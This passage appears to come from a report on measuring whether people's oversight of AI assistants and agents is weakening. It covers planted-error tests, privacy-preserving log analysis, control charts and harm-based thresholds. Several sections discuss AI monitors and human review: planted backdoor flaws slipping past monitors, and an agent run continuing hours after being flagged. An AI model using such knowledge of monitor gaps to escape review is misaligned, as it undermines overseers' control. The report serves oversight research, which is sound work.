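Based on the old calibration, the catch rate appears to have fallen, but it has risen. The provider therefore needs a new planted-error sample after every new model or interface change that could affect how people check. A sample of 770 would have about an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 15% among users who ask no questions.

Calibration saves a lot of testing while the relationship holds. In the example, the sampling error on the estimated two-point fall is about 0.4 points either way. Detecting the same fall with planted errors alone would take about 4,800 trials in each year. But this precision depends on the relationship staying the same, so a provider should also repeat the test at fixed intervals when it hasn't knowingly changed anything.

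Volunteers may also differ from other users. The calculation adjusts for how often they question answers, but not for any greater skill at spotting errors when they do. Inviting a random sample of users and reporting how many agree to take part would show how serious this problem might be.

### Consent and deception

A test loses much of its value if people know exactly when it is happening. Hutchison and colleagues didn't tell students in advance about the planted suggestions, and their university's ethics board approved the deception. But the students had agreed to take part in a study, while someone using a commercial assistant for work hasn't agreed to receive false information.

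Airport screening offers a reasonable compromise, because officers know that the system plants images but not which bags will contain them. A provider could ask users to opt in to occasional tests and then reveal each one immediately. Some users would probably become more alert, but if the notice and the frequency of tests stayed the same, the provider could still compare catch rates from one year to the next.

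Employees have less freedom to refuse, and the results could affect their jobs. Under EU rules, airport officers who score below a minimum on planted images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. An employer that tests each developer eight times a year has far too little data for such a decision, so it should use the results only for groups.

### Removing the error safely

The safest planted error exists only on the screen, as in Anthropic's test. If the removal step fails, the worst outcome should be a confusing message. A bug inserted into a company's real code is much riskier, because a colleague might copy it or build on it before the tester removes it. Testers can avoid this risk by planting the bug in a separate copy of the code that nobody can release.

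A planted error may also distract someone from a real one. Buser and colleagues report in their 2023 field study that officers rescreened every bag that had contained a planted image. The aviation authorities allowed the study on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped the study immediately if it threatened security. A provider could similarly show the user the original request again after each test and stop testing if the catch rate falls below a set level.

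Tests can also create false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no image was planted. An AI user might similarly assume a dangerous command is another test and approve it. The explanation after each test should therefore include a reminder that real errors also occur, and users should never earn a reward for approving a planted error.

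### Planted errors that look artificial

People may learn to recognise the test instead of the error. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 airport officers rated 600 planted images. They judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase, so realism depended heavily on how the software placed the items.

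Mistakes that AI models have already made are a natural source of realistic planted errors. Before using them, a tester could mix them with fresh mistakes and ask experts which ones were planted. If the experts do no better than guessing, ordinary users are unlikely to spot the difference. Showing each error to a person only once would stop them from memorising it.

Even realistic errors vary greatly in how hard they are to catch, as they did in the laboratory study of silent errors. A provider could therefore produce almost any overall catch rate by choosing different errors. It should publish results by type of error and keep the mix constant. It should also reuse some errors from one year to the next, showing them only to people who haven't seen them, so that a change in difficulty isn't mistaken for a change in users.

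### Natural errors discovered later

A provider can avoid deceiving anyone by looking for real errors that came to light after the user's decision. For example, a developer may revert an agent's change, a customer may report a wrong answer, or an expert may review old work. The analyst then checks the log to see whether the user objected at the time.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions under manual and automatic approval worked in a similar way. A model scored how much harm each action caused and how explicitly the user had asked for it, and this revealed harmful actions that went ahead under manual approval. The comparison doesn't give a catch rate, because it doesn't count the harmful actions that users stopped, and it misses errors the safety systems didn't flag.

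A catch rate calculated only from known errors can be badly misleading. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 consequential errors. Users catch 400 immediately, and 150 of the other 600 are discovered later. The true catch rate is 40%, but the rate among known errors is 400 out of 550, or 73%. If users become less careful, they might catch only 300 immediately and discover only 70 of the other 700 later. The rate among known errors would rise to 81%, although the true rate had fallen to 30%.

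Reverted changes are also an imperfect measure of missed errors, because developers revert correct code when requirements change. Errors take time to surface, so recent months will seem to contain fewer missed errors than older ones. Giving every month the same follow-up period, such as 90 days, corrects for this delay but not for reverts of correct code.

Expert review of a random sample of outputs removes most of the bias if the experts don't see how the user responded. This takes a lot of expert time because most outputs are correct. If 2% of outputs contain a consequential error, experts would have to review about 38,500 to find 770 errors, even if they missed none.

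Experts miss errors too, but comparing two independent reviews of the same outputs can help estimate how many. If one expert finds 60 errors, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two lists contain 80 different errors, so about 20 are on neither. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the true total will be higher. A smaller review can still be worthwhile, because each silent error it finds can become a realistic planted error for the next test.

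## What privacy protection lets an analyst see

The best way to tell from a log whether oversight is declining is to follow the same people for months and record how often each one questions an answer or stops an agent. This is also the most intrusive use of a log, because it turns conversations about someone's health, debts or job into a history of their habits. Providers therefore show researchers far less than they store. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, researchers extract only general patterns and trends from its logs.

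Protecting users' privacy and measuring how they change over time conflict less than they seem to. A program has to connect a person's conversations in January with those in December, but the analyst only needs the average change across many people. How far the analyst can trust that average depends on what the privacy protections remove.

### How Clio turns conversations into totals

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this kind of research and now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in four steps:

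1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details.
2. The software groups conversations whose answers are similar.
3. It drops any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a further automated check removes groups whose descriptions contain private information.

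Analysts see the group descriptions and totals but not the conversations. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a model acting as an auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The model had correctly classified 98% of a set of test examples.

If a question has fixed answers, such as whether the user disputes a claim, the tool counts them. The privacy steps therefore barely change an overall questioning rate like the provider's 20% or 14%. Analysts will find it much harder to check whether the labels are right and to break the rate down by group.

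### Labels that nobody can check

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude use, but gave them only totals and group descriptions. Anthropic reports that badly worded questions can put conversations in the wrong categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations themselves. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

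Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model required to make a judgement about every conversation will make one even when the text gives it little to go on. Asking "How did the user check the answer?" would probably lead the model to report checking in conversations that contain none, so it needs the option of answering "no visible checking".

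Summaries can also omit the behaviour an analyst is looking for. Tamkin and colleagues had people compare 200 conversations with their summaries. Of the 100 chosen at random, 93% had accurate summaries. The main errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. A summary could easily omit a single request for a source, so the model should look for checking by the user in the full conversation.

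That review was possible because Anthropic allows a few authorised staff to read conversations for limited purposes. A provider could ask such staff to label a random sample and then publish the classifier's error rates without releasing any text. Staff would have to read a few thousand conversations, which is a real loss of privacy, but unless the classifier's error rates are known, the questioning rate is of little use for detecting a small decline.

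Deletion is harder to work around. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so it can save last year's labels and the rate calculated from them, but it can't run a new classifier on all of last year's chats. A small archive from users who agree to longer storage would let Anthropic run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations.

### Small groups disappear

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't identify rare patterns, even when they may be very consequential. This seriously limits its use for measuring oversight, because a decline may matter most among a small number of people doing dangerous work.

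Suppose a provider requires at least 100 users per group, and its sample includes 60 nurses who each had one conversation about drug doses. The share of these conversations that contain questioning falls from 40% to 10%, but the analyst can't see the drop because the group is too small to be shown. If the provider merges the group into a health category with 5,000 conversations, only 18 fewer contain questioning, so the category's rate drops by less than 0.4 percentage points.

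Minimum sizes can also create false trends. A group that grew from 90 users one year to 110 the next would appear in the results for the first time, even if its members behaved as before. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, so later releases may omit groups that earlier ones included. Applying the higher minimum to both years would make them comparable.

For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without these minimums, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic could technically study the nurses the same way, but users might reasonably object if a system for catching abuse began recording how carefully they check answers. Data-protection law also generally limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes.

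Researchers also disagree about whether minimum group sizes protect people well enough. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the 2026 studies and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that minimum group sizes and automated audits are not enough to protect users, and that the Imperial test did not settle the question.

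### How differential privacy works

An analyst can work out a hidden figure from the ones shown. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The tool hides the high-frustration category because it is too small, but anyone can subtract to find that one user was highly frustrated.

Differential privacy limits such deductions by adding random noise to the published figures. It guarantees that any result is almost as likely whether or not a particular person's data are included. In its simplest form, for any set of possible results,

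probability with the person's data ≤ exp(ε) × probability without them

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, including one person can multiply the probability of a result by at most 2.7.

The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism. It adds noise *x* with a probability density proportional to exp(−|*x*| / *b*), where

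*b* = largest number one person can add to the count / ε

The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × *b*. If one user can add up to 20 conversations and ε is 1, *b* is 20 and the standard deviation is about 28. That is less than 0.1% of a count of 40,000, but it is too large for a count of 40 to be useful. The published figure could easily be 5 or 90, and about one time in 20 it would be off by more than 60 in either direction.

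Tracking a trend requires more noise in each count, because every release uses part of the privacy budget. If the provider publishes the count every month and wants ε = 1 to cover the whole year, each month gets a twelfth of the budget, and the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 340. The large count would still be accurate to within about 2% in most months.

The order of the calculations also affects accuracy. Suppose a provider wants to standardise its questioning rate by 50 tasks, five levels of experience and four products. A sample of 100,000 conversations, if evenly spread, then has 100 in each of 1,000 cells. If the provider adds the noise to every cell and an analyst standardises afterwards, the noise alone gives the resulting rate a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. If the provider standardises first and adds noise once, the standard deviation is about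 0.03 points. Standardising first also avoids losing cells that fall below the minimum size. The same approach would work for changes within users, with the provider calculating the average change internally and releasing one noisy number.

### What private summaries of AI use lose

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a differentially private system modelled on Clio and tested it on public chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in the private summaries:

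| Privacy setting | Topics recovered | Groups of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 90.7% | not given |
| Very low | 72.3% | about 3,700 |
| Low | 46.1% | about 3,300 |
| Medium | 27.1% | not given |
| High | 7.8% | about 300 |

Even the "high" setting gave fairly weak privacy protection, since its separate allowances for grouping, keywords and group sizes add up to ε = 5. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the private grouping method, which found fewer usable groups as the noise increased. When a topic disappears, an analyst can no longer tell whether people started questioning the AI's output on it less or stopped bringing the topic to the AI.

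*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids that grouping method by publishing a noisy list of common keywords, asking a model to propose topics from the list, and then assigning each document to a topic. With a smaller privacy budget, its topics become broader rather than incoherent. It outperformed Urania overall, especially when the privacy budget was small. The tests used material such as banking queries, film reviews and news articles, so the system may perform differently on long conversations.

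Both systems protect a single conversation, not everything a person has said. If ε is 1 for each conversation, it is 20 for someone with 20 conversations. That person's data could then change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to exp(20), about 485 million, which is almost no limit. Cohen and colleagues list user-level protection and regular updates as problems for future work, and a study of declining oversight would need both.

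Discovering new topics privately is difficult, but an analyst who only wants to track questioning can avoid that part of the problem. The provider can fix a list of tasks in advance and count questioning within each. The only loss of accuracy then comes from the noise added to those counts, which is small for common tasks. However, a fixed list will miss new kinds of use.

### Who is missing from the data

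Privacy choices and contracts exclude whole groups of users from analysis. The 2026 studies excluded business accounts and API customers. The Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The original Clio study left out customers whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. Anthropic also can't reliably link requests into sessions, or directly measure how long someone has used a product, for agents that other companies build on its models.

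The people in the data probably differ from those left out. Business users are more likely to have professional tasks, colleagues who review their work and rules about checking. People who share their data may also be more trusting, though it's unclear whether they check less. Anthropic cautions that even the Fluency Index sample probably overrepresents early adopters.

As with checks made outside the chat, a stable difference between the users in the data and those left out wouldn't distort a trend, but people moving in or out of the data would. If professionals question the AI more than other users do, and employers buy business accounts for many of them, the questioning rate in the consumer log will fall even though no one questions the AI less than before.

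A provider can at least calculate how different the missing users would have to be. Suppose 30% of conversations are missing, and everyone's questioning rate was 20% in the first year. The visible rate then falls to 14%. For the true overall rate to have stayed at 20%, the rate among the missing users must have risen to

(20% − 0.7 × 14%) / 0.3 = 34%

A rise that large seems unlikely, so missing users probably couldn't explain the whole drop. If half the conversations were missing, a rise to 26% would be enough to explain it, which is more plausible. The provider should therefore publish what share of use its sample covers and report any change in its consent settings.

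### Employers that monitor their own staff

An employer can often see much more than a provider's researchers can. According to Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a post by a software vendor, companies have been able since August to retrieve full transcripts of sessions on their developers' machines. An employer could use these records to follow each developer for a year, read individual cases and compare them with later bug reports. It could also give each developer a vigilance score, which would affect that person much more directly than a provider's research would.

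In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the UK Information Commissioner's Office tells employers to have a clear purpose, explain the monitoring to staff and use the least intrusive way to achieve that purpose. Employers must assess the risks before they start if the monitoring is likely to seriously affect people's rights. The office warns that consent is usually a poor legal basis, because workers may not feel free to refuse. These requirements still apply after names are removed from the log if the employer can match account numbers to staff.

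In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Staff may reasonably ask whether a low score could keep them from being promoted, and whether the employer will also count the time they need for checking. A company that demands both more output and more vigilance could punish people for a workload it created.

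Scoring also changes the behaviour it measures. The reviewer in the first example intervened on 125 of 1,000 outputs and caught 30 errors. If the employer rewards interventions, the reviewer could object to another 95 correct outputs and raise the count to 220 without catching any more errors. Announcing the monitoring might make people more careful for a few weeks, and their return to normal would then look like a decline.

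For most employers, the sensible choice is to report results only for large groups, keep them out of performance reviews and use them to improve tools or training. A team of eight is too small to report on separately, because if its total falls by nine interventions in the week that one member is on holiday, colleagues can guess how many that person usually makes.

### Tenure bands, volunteer panels and outside researchers

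Three compromises would preserve some of what a trend needs. They deal with different alternative explanations for a fall in questioning:

| Possible explanation | Tenure bands | Volunteer panel | Outside researchers with supervised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | Yes, if also split by task | Yes | Yes, for common tasks |
| New users | Yes | Yes | Only if the provider adds tenure |
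| Users leaving | Only with individual changes | Partly | No, if each study uses a new sample |
| Checks outside the chat | No | Partly, through interviews | No |
| Classifier errors | No | Yes, if members let staff read chats | Only on public conversations |

**Tenure bands** are the simplest option. A server replaces each user's sign-up date with a broad band, such as "under a month" or "over six months", and the analyst sees only the questioning rate in each band. Anthropic's figures on how automatic approval and interruptions vary with experience already take a similar form. Bands can show whether a fall in the overall questioning rate comes from an influx of beginners, but the longest band contains only people who stayed.

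A better version would compare each user's questioning rate with their rate a few months earlier and report only whether it had fallen. The comparison could run on the user's device, so the provider wouldn't need to store their history. The device could also randomise its report, sending the true result 73% of the time and the opposite result otherwise, which provides differential privacy with ε = 1 for a single report. With 10,000 users, the provider could still estimate the share whose questioning had fallen to within about two percentage points. A trusted server could produce a far more precise estimate, but users would have to share their histories with it.

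Either version requires enough conversations from each person. A study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months. That is an average of 1.7 sessions per person, even though users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A provider that wants to follow individuals should sample people and include all their sessions.

**Volunteer panels** allow the most complete measurement. Members could agree to long-term storage, let staff read some of their chats, describe checks they made elsewhere and take occasional tests with planted errors. Anthropic's interview studies are a partial precedent. Anthropic tells participants that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, and may analyse the answers of people who return for later studies to see how their views change.

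A panel doesn't need to be huge. Suppose 1,000 members each have 20 conversations in each of two periods, and their true questioning rates change by different amounts, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The panel would measure the average change to within about one point. The larger worry is that volunteers may be unusually careful, become more careful because someone is watching, or drop out when they get bored.

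Outside researchers address a different weakness, the provider's commercial interest in the answer. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but it couldn't block unwelcome findings. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word, which provides a useful baseline from a single period. The sample for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included sessions from before and after a model release, so it could help show what changed after the release.

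The pilot wasn't designed to follow people over time, however. Each study used its own random sample, and Anthropic's privacy analysis relies on this to stop anyone from identifying users by combining results. Anthropic says it would revisit that analysis if it supported research over time. It wants released data to meet three tests from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation: nobody should be able to single out a person's record, link it to other information about them, or infer something specific about them. A month-by-month history of one user's checking would probably fail the first test, so it would have to stay on the provider's servers. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run.

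The most promising arrangement would have outside researchers run a volunteer panel while the provider publishes questioning rates by tenure and task for all the users it can include. The researchers could then compare panel members with other users in the same tenure and task groups. If questioning fell by six points in the panel but only two in the full log, they would know not to apply the panel's result to everyone else.

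## Deciding how large a decline should cause concern

If users question answers less often even after a provider has corrected for changes in tasks, users and products, the provider has to decide whether the decline is large enough to act on. No AI company, regulator or standards body appears to have published a threshold for this. Several documents recommend measuring oversight but don't say what result would be too low.

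The most developed proposal is in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They want a US government centre to set a reporting standard for companies whose agents carry out AI research. Companies would report what share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The proposal sets no maximum acceptable share. Companies also seem to know little about how well their human reviewers perform. The paper says that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the human step of its monitoring, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

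Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. It warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping and that short response times may indicate fatigue, but gives no threshold for either. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. That would identify a reviewer who is less careful than the rest of the team, but it would miss a decline across the whole team.

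### Detectable declines and important ones

Suppose users check facts in 9% of conversations, close to the rate in the Fluency Index, and the rate falls to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs the following number of conversations in each period:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.09 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.09 − 0.08)² ≈ 12,200

This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and the classifier makes no mistakes. An analyst who counts individual replies rather than conversations needs a larger sample, because replies in the same conversation resemble one another. With five replies per conversation and the correlation of 0.207 that Biswas and Lin found, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.207, to about 22,300 replies.

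A large provider can easily collect that many conversations, so almost any change will be statistically significant. With five million conversations in each period, it would usually detect a fall from 9.00% to 8.95%. That is one fewer conversation with fact-checking in every 2,000, which is too small a decline to justify redesigning a product.

Logs contain much less data on the actions that matter most. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of a sample of its customers' tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, a log would need about 1.5 million tool calls to contain 12,200 irreversible ones. A provider could therefore have more than enough data to detect a trivial change in oversight of everyday actions, but too little to detect a serious change in oversight of dangerous ones.

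### Setting the threshold from harm

The size of decline that matters depends on what uncaught errors cost:

expected loss = uses × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per uncaught error

Take the assistant from the earlier examples, which turns meeting notes into task lists and prepares payments. A mistake in a task list wastes 30 minutes, and a wrong account number takes 100 hours to sort out. The company uses the assistant 100,000 times a year for each job, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 50% on both:

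| | Task lists | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Errors a year | 5,000 | 100 |
| Uncaught at a 60% catch rate | 2,000 | 40 |
| Uncaught at a 50% catch rate | 2,500 | 50 |
| Extra loss a year | 250 hours | 1,000 hours |

Suppose a confirmation screen would restore the old catch rate but take 20 seconds per use, or about 556 hours a year for each job. The company should add the screen for payments, even though they contain only a fiftieth as many errors as the task lists. For the task lists, the screen would cost more than twice what it saved, so the company should not add it there.

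The same figures give a threshold for each job:

smallest fall worth reversing = cost of the remedy / (uses × error rate × loss per uncaught error)

The threshold is a fall in the catch rate of 22 percentage points for task lists and 5.6 points for payments. It depends on the accuracy of the inputs. If the true error rate for payments were 0.05%, the threshold would double to about 11 points, and the ten-point fall would no longer justify the screen. A company should therefore try a range of plausible error rates before relying on the answer.

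Lijo applied similar reasoning to an exercise in which reviewers checked briefs that an AI had drafted. Trusting the AI too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The time saved would outweigh the errors only if each uncaught error wasted less than about 95 minutes, but in the exercise each one wasted 600.

Sometimes the calculation suggests that people can stop checking altogether, but supporting that conclusion takes a long run of audits that find no errors. In Lijo's exercise, the AI made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which shows only that its error rate was probably below 2.1%.

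Companies can't rely on noticing the extra losses as they happen. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions see only the errors their reviewers catch. In the payments example, the finance department would have caught 60 errors in the first year and 50 in the second, and could easily have concluded that the assistant had improved.

### Watching a series of weekly rates

A provider that measures questioning every week needs a rule for when to investigate a decline. Repeated significance tests raise too many false alarms, as Li's simulations showed. Factories have used control charts for the same problem since the 1920s. These charts compare each new measurement with limits based on a stable baseline period.

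Suppose that over a 12-week baseline, users questioned the AI in an average of 20% of conversations, with a week-to-week standard deviation of one percentage point. The provider should calculate this standard deviation from the weekly rates themselves, because holidays and news make them vary more than sampling error alone would. A basic control chart raises an alarm when a week's rate falls more than three standard deviations below the baseline average, here below 17%. If the true rate stays at 20%, a false alarm occurs about once in 14 years. The chart detects sudden collapses well, but it would take an average of 44 weeks to detect a drop in the true rate to 19%.

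A cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, detects small, lasting declines much sooner by adding them up:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (baseline − rate in week *t*) / standard deviation − *k*)

The allowance *k* stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. Analysts usually set it at half the shift they want to detect, so *k* = 0.5 is designed for a fall of one standard deviation. The rule raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*, here 4. The following series shows how it works:

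| Week | Questioning rate | Added to the sum | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.3% | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 19.8% | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 18.9% | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 18.4% | +1.1 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 19.2% | +0.3 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 18.7% | +0.8 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 18.6% | +0.9 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 18.8% | +0.7 | 4.4 (alarm) |

The rate did not come near 17% in any week, so the basic chart would not have raised an alarm. The running sum was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the decline began in week 4. Since then, the rate has averaged about 1.2 points below the baseline.

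With these settings, the rule detects a lasting one-point fall after about eight weeks on average and raises a false alarm about once every six and a half years. The false alarm rate depends heavily on the baseline. A baseline averaged over 12 weeks could easily be 0.3 points too high by chance, and the rule would then raise a false alarm about every 60 weeks. False alarms also increase with the number of charts. A provider that tracked 50 types of task separately would get one about every seven weeks, even if every baseline were perfect.

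An alarm shows that the rate has probably changed, but the change may be too small to matter. In the earlier calibration example, a six-point fall in the questioning rate corresponded to a fall of about two points in the catch rate. On that basis, the 1.2-point fall in the table corresponds to a fall of about 0.4 points in the catch rate, which justifies some of an analyst's time but probably not a new interface. A provider could make the chart less sensitive, but the relationship between the two rates can change, and a small fall in questioning could then accompany a much larger fall in the catch rate. It is therefore safer to investigate small changes and reserve expensive responses for when the measured catch rate falls.

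The provider needs a new baseline after each change to the model or interface. Each reset leaves a gap in coverage while the new baseline accumulates, and a product that changes every month may never have 12 stable weeks. Resets can also hide a gradual decline. If each of four releases a year lowered questioning by one point and the provider reset the chart each time, the rate would fall by four points without triggering an alarm. To prevent this, the provider can keep the original baseline for a yearly comparison, use randomised releases to estimate how much each one changed the rate, and repeat the same planted-error test throughout.

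### A proposal for graded responses

The following scheme is a proposal, not an established standard. It asks for stronger evidence as the responses become more costly:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| The standardised proxy falls enough to trigger the alarm | Investigate changes in the classifier, model, product and users |
| The proxy also falls among the same users on consequential tasks | Measure the catch rate with planted errors |
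| The measured catch rate is below what the stakes allow | Change the product or the oversight arrangement |

Suppose the provider whose questioning rate fell from 20% to 14% standardises by task and finds a fall of three points, which is still large enough to trigger the alarm. It then follows the same users on medical and financial questions and finds that their questioning rate fell from 25% to 19%, so it recruits volunteers for a planted-error test. If the volunteers catch 75% of serious errors and the stakes require 70%, the provider can keep the product as it is and repeat the test later. If they catch 50%, it should act, even if it never finds out why questioning fell.

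The scheme's main weakness is that it starts with a proxy, which may not change when the catch rate falls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before any specific failure gets through, so waiting for incidents isn't safe either. For the most dangerous tasks, providers and employers should run planted-error tests on a fixed schedule, whatever the proxy shows.

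Workload can also reveal a problem before any trend does. If reviewers need three minutes per output and receive 1,000 outputs a day, they need 50 hours of review time each day. Four reviewers with six hours each have only 24, so they must skip more than half the outputs or rush them. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that having less time weakens review. When promotions reduced the hours available for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

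Backlogs matter too, because an agent can do more damage while it waits for someone to stop it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They propose measuring the full time from the agent's action to the remedy. At Anthropic, people review about 50 flagged transcripts a week, so at that pace they would need nearly two years to review 5,000 flags from a single incident. The company could presumably speed up in an emergency, but a steadily growing queue is a good reason to skip the first step of the scheme.

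If the catch rate is too low, telling people to pay more attention probably won't be enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agent designs weaken people's ability to oversee them. They recommend pausing deliberately at important decisions, rotating reviewers and helping people maintain their skills at tasks the agent has taken over. They would probably object to waiting for a measured decline before acting, and that objection is reasonable for easy measures such as rotation. The graded scheme makes more sense for changes that slow everyone down or take decisions away from people.

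Anthropic's automatic approval mode belongs in the last category. Its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the planted-error test, while people refused 13.6%. If people also reviewed everything the check allowed, and their mistakes were independent of its mistakes, the combined catch rate would be 1 − 0.11 × 0.864, or 90.5%, only 1.5 percentage points higher than the check alone. A company choosing between arrangements should compare their combined catch rates, because a decline in human attention does much less harm if something else reliably catches the same errors, and more if people and the automated check tend to miss the same ones.

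### Fixed floors and relative declines

A company can act when the catch rate falls by a set proportion or when it drops below a fixed floor. A proportional rule treats a fall from 80% to 60% the same as one from 20% to 15%, since both are falls of a quarter. It would also not flag a team whose catch rate had always been 15%. A floor of 50% would flag that team immediately, but not a team whose rate had fallen from 90% to 55%.

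It therefore makes sense to use a floor to decide when to change the system and a relative decline to decide when to investigate. The floor can come from the number of uncaught errors the company is willing to tolerate:

minimum catch rate = 1 − tolerable uncaught errors / (uses × error rate)

If the payments assistant makes 100 errors a year and the company can tolerate 30 uncaught ones, the floor for the catch rate is 70%. If use doubles and errors double with it, the floor rises to 85%. If a better model cuts the errors to 25 a year, the company could meet its limit with no checking. Because use and models change, a fixed floor will soon be wrong. This approach also suits errors that could kill someone, where an average loss in hours is a poor guide and the tolerable number may be close to zero.

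A floor for a raw proxy, such as "users must question at least 15% of answers", makes much less sense. The rate could fall below the floor simply because the AI had improved and users had fewer legitimate objections.

Clinical laboratories, which Pistillo and colleagues mention as a precedent for planted flaws, face floors that vary with the stakes. US rules require them to regularly test samples whose contents an outside body already knows. They must get at least 80% right for most tests but 100% for blood groups, where a mistake could make a transfusion fatal. A laboratory that fails the same test in two rounds running, or in two out of three, faces more serious consequences than one that fails once. This makes it less likely that a laboratory will face those consequences because of bad luck.

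The provider also needs a rule for handling sampling error. Suppose the floor for the catch rate is 70% and people catch 66 of 100 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 75%, so the test can't show whether they meet the floor. For a low-stakes product, the provider could reasonably carry on and collect more data. For payments or drug doses, it should have to show that the catch rate is above the floor before it relies on human review.

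### Clinical alerts and insurance denials

Hospitals have logged doctors' responses to automated warnings for years. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous dose, and the doctor can override the warning. A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that doctors are inattentive, because an override can be the right decision. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 such alerts. They checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged 53% of the sample appropriate.

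Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts at almost the same rate (77.4% and 78.0%), but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of those for kidney function. Clinicians therefore wrongly overrode about 6% of allergy alerts and 69% of kidney function alerts. A hospital that set a single limit on overrides would have treated the two alike. The difference was visible only because experts in the study reviewed individual decisions, and an AI provider could do the same with a sample of approvals.

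Some logs are easier to interpret. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm had flagged the claims because the treatment didn't match the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the process used simple technology to speed up payments and didn't deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment.

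Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so that figure is very strong evidence that doctors weren't reviewing individual cases. It doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since a simple matching rule may often be right. A fall in average review time from 60 seconds to 50 would be much weaker evidence, because easier cases, more practice or a better display could explain it. Extreme values are safer grounds for an accusation than trends because they don't depend on a baseline and have few innocent explanations.

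*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, applies the same logic to overrides. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing its work. How convincing this is depends on the number of decisions. If outputs contain errors independently, the chance that a reviewer with no false alarms rejects nothing is

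(1 − error rate × catch rate)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of outputs. With an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 50%, a reviewer would get through 20 outputs without a rejection 82% of the time, so this would mean little. They would get through 500 less than 1% of the time. A reviewer who rejects none of 500 outputs almost certainly catches fewer than half the errors, and probably fewer than 30%. This assumes that the log records every rejection and that the error rate is right for that reviewer's work.

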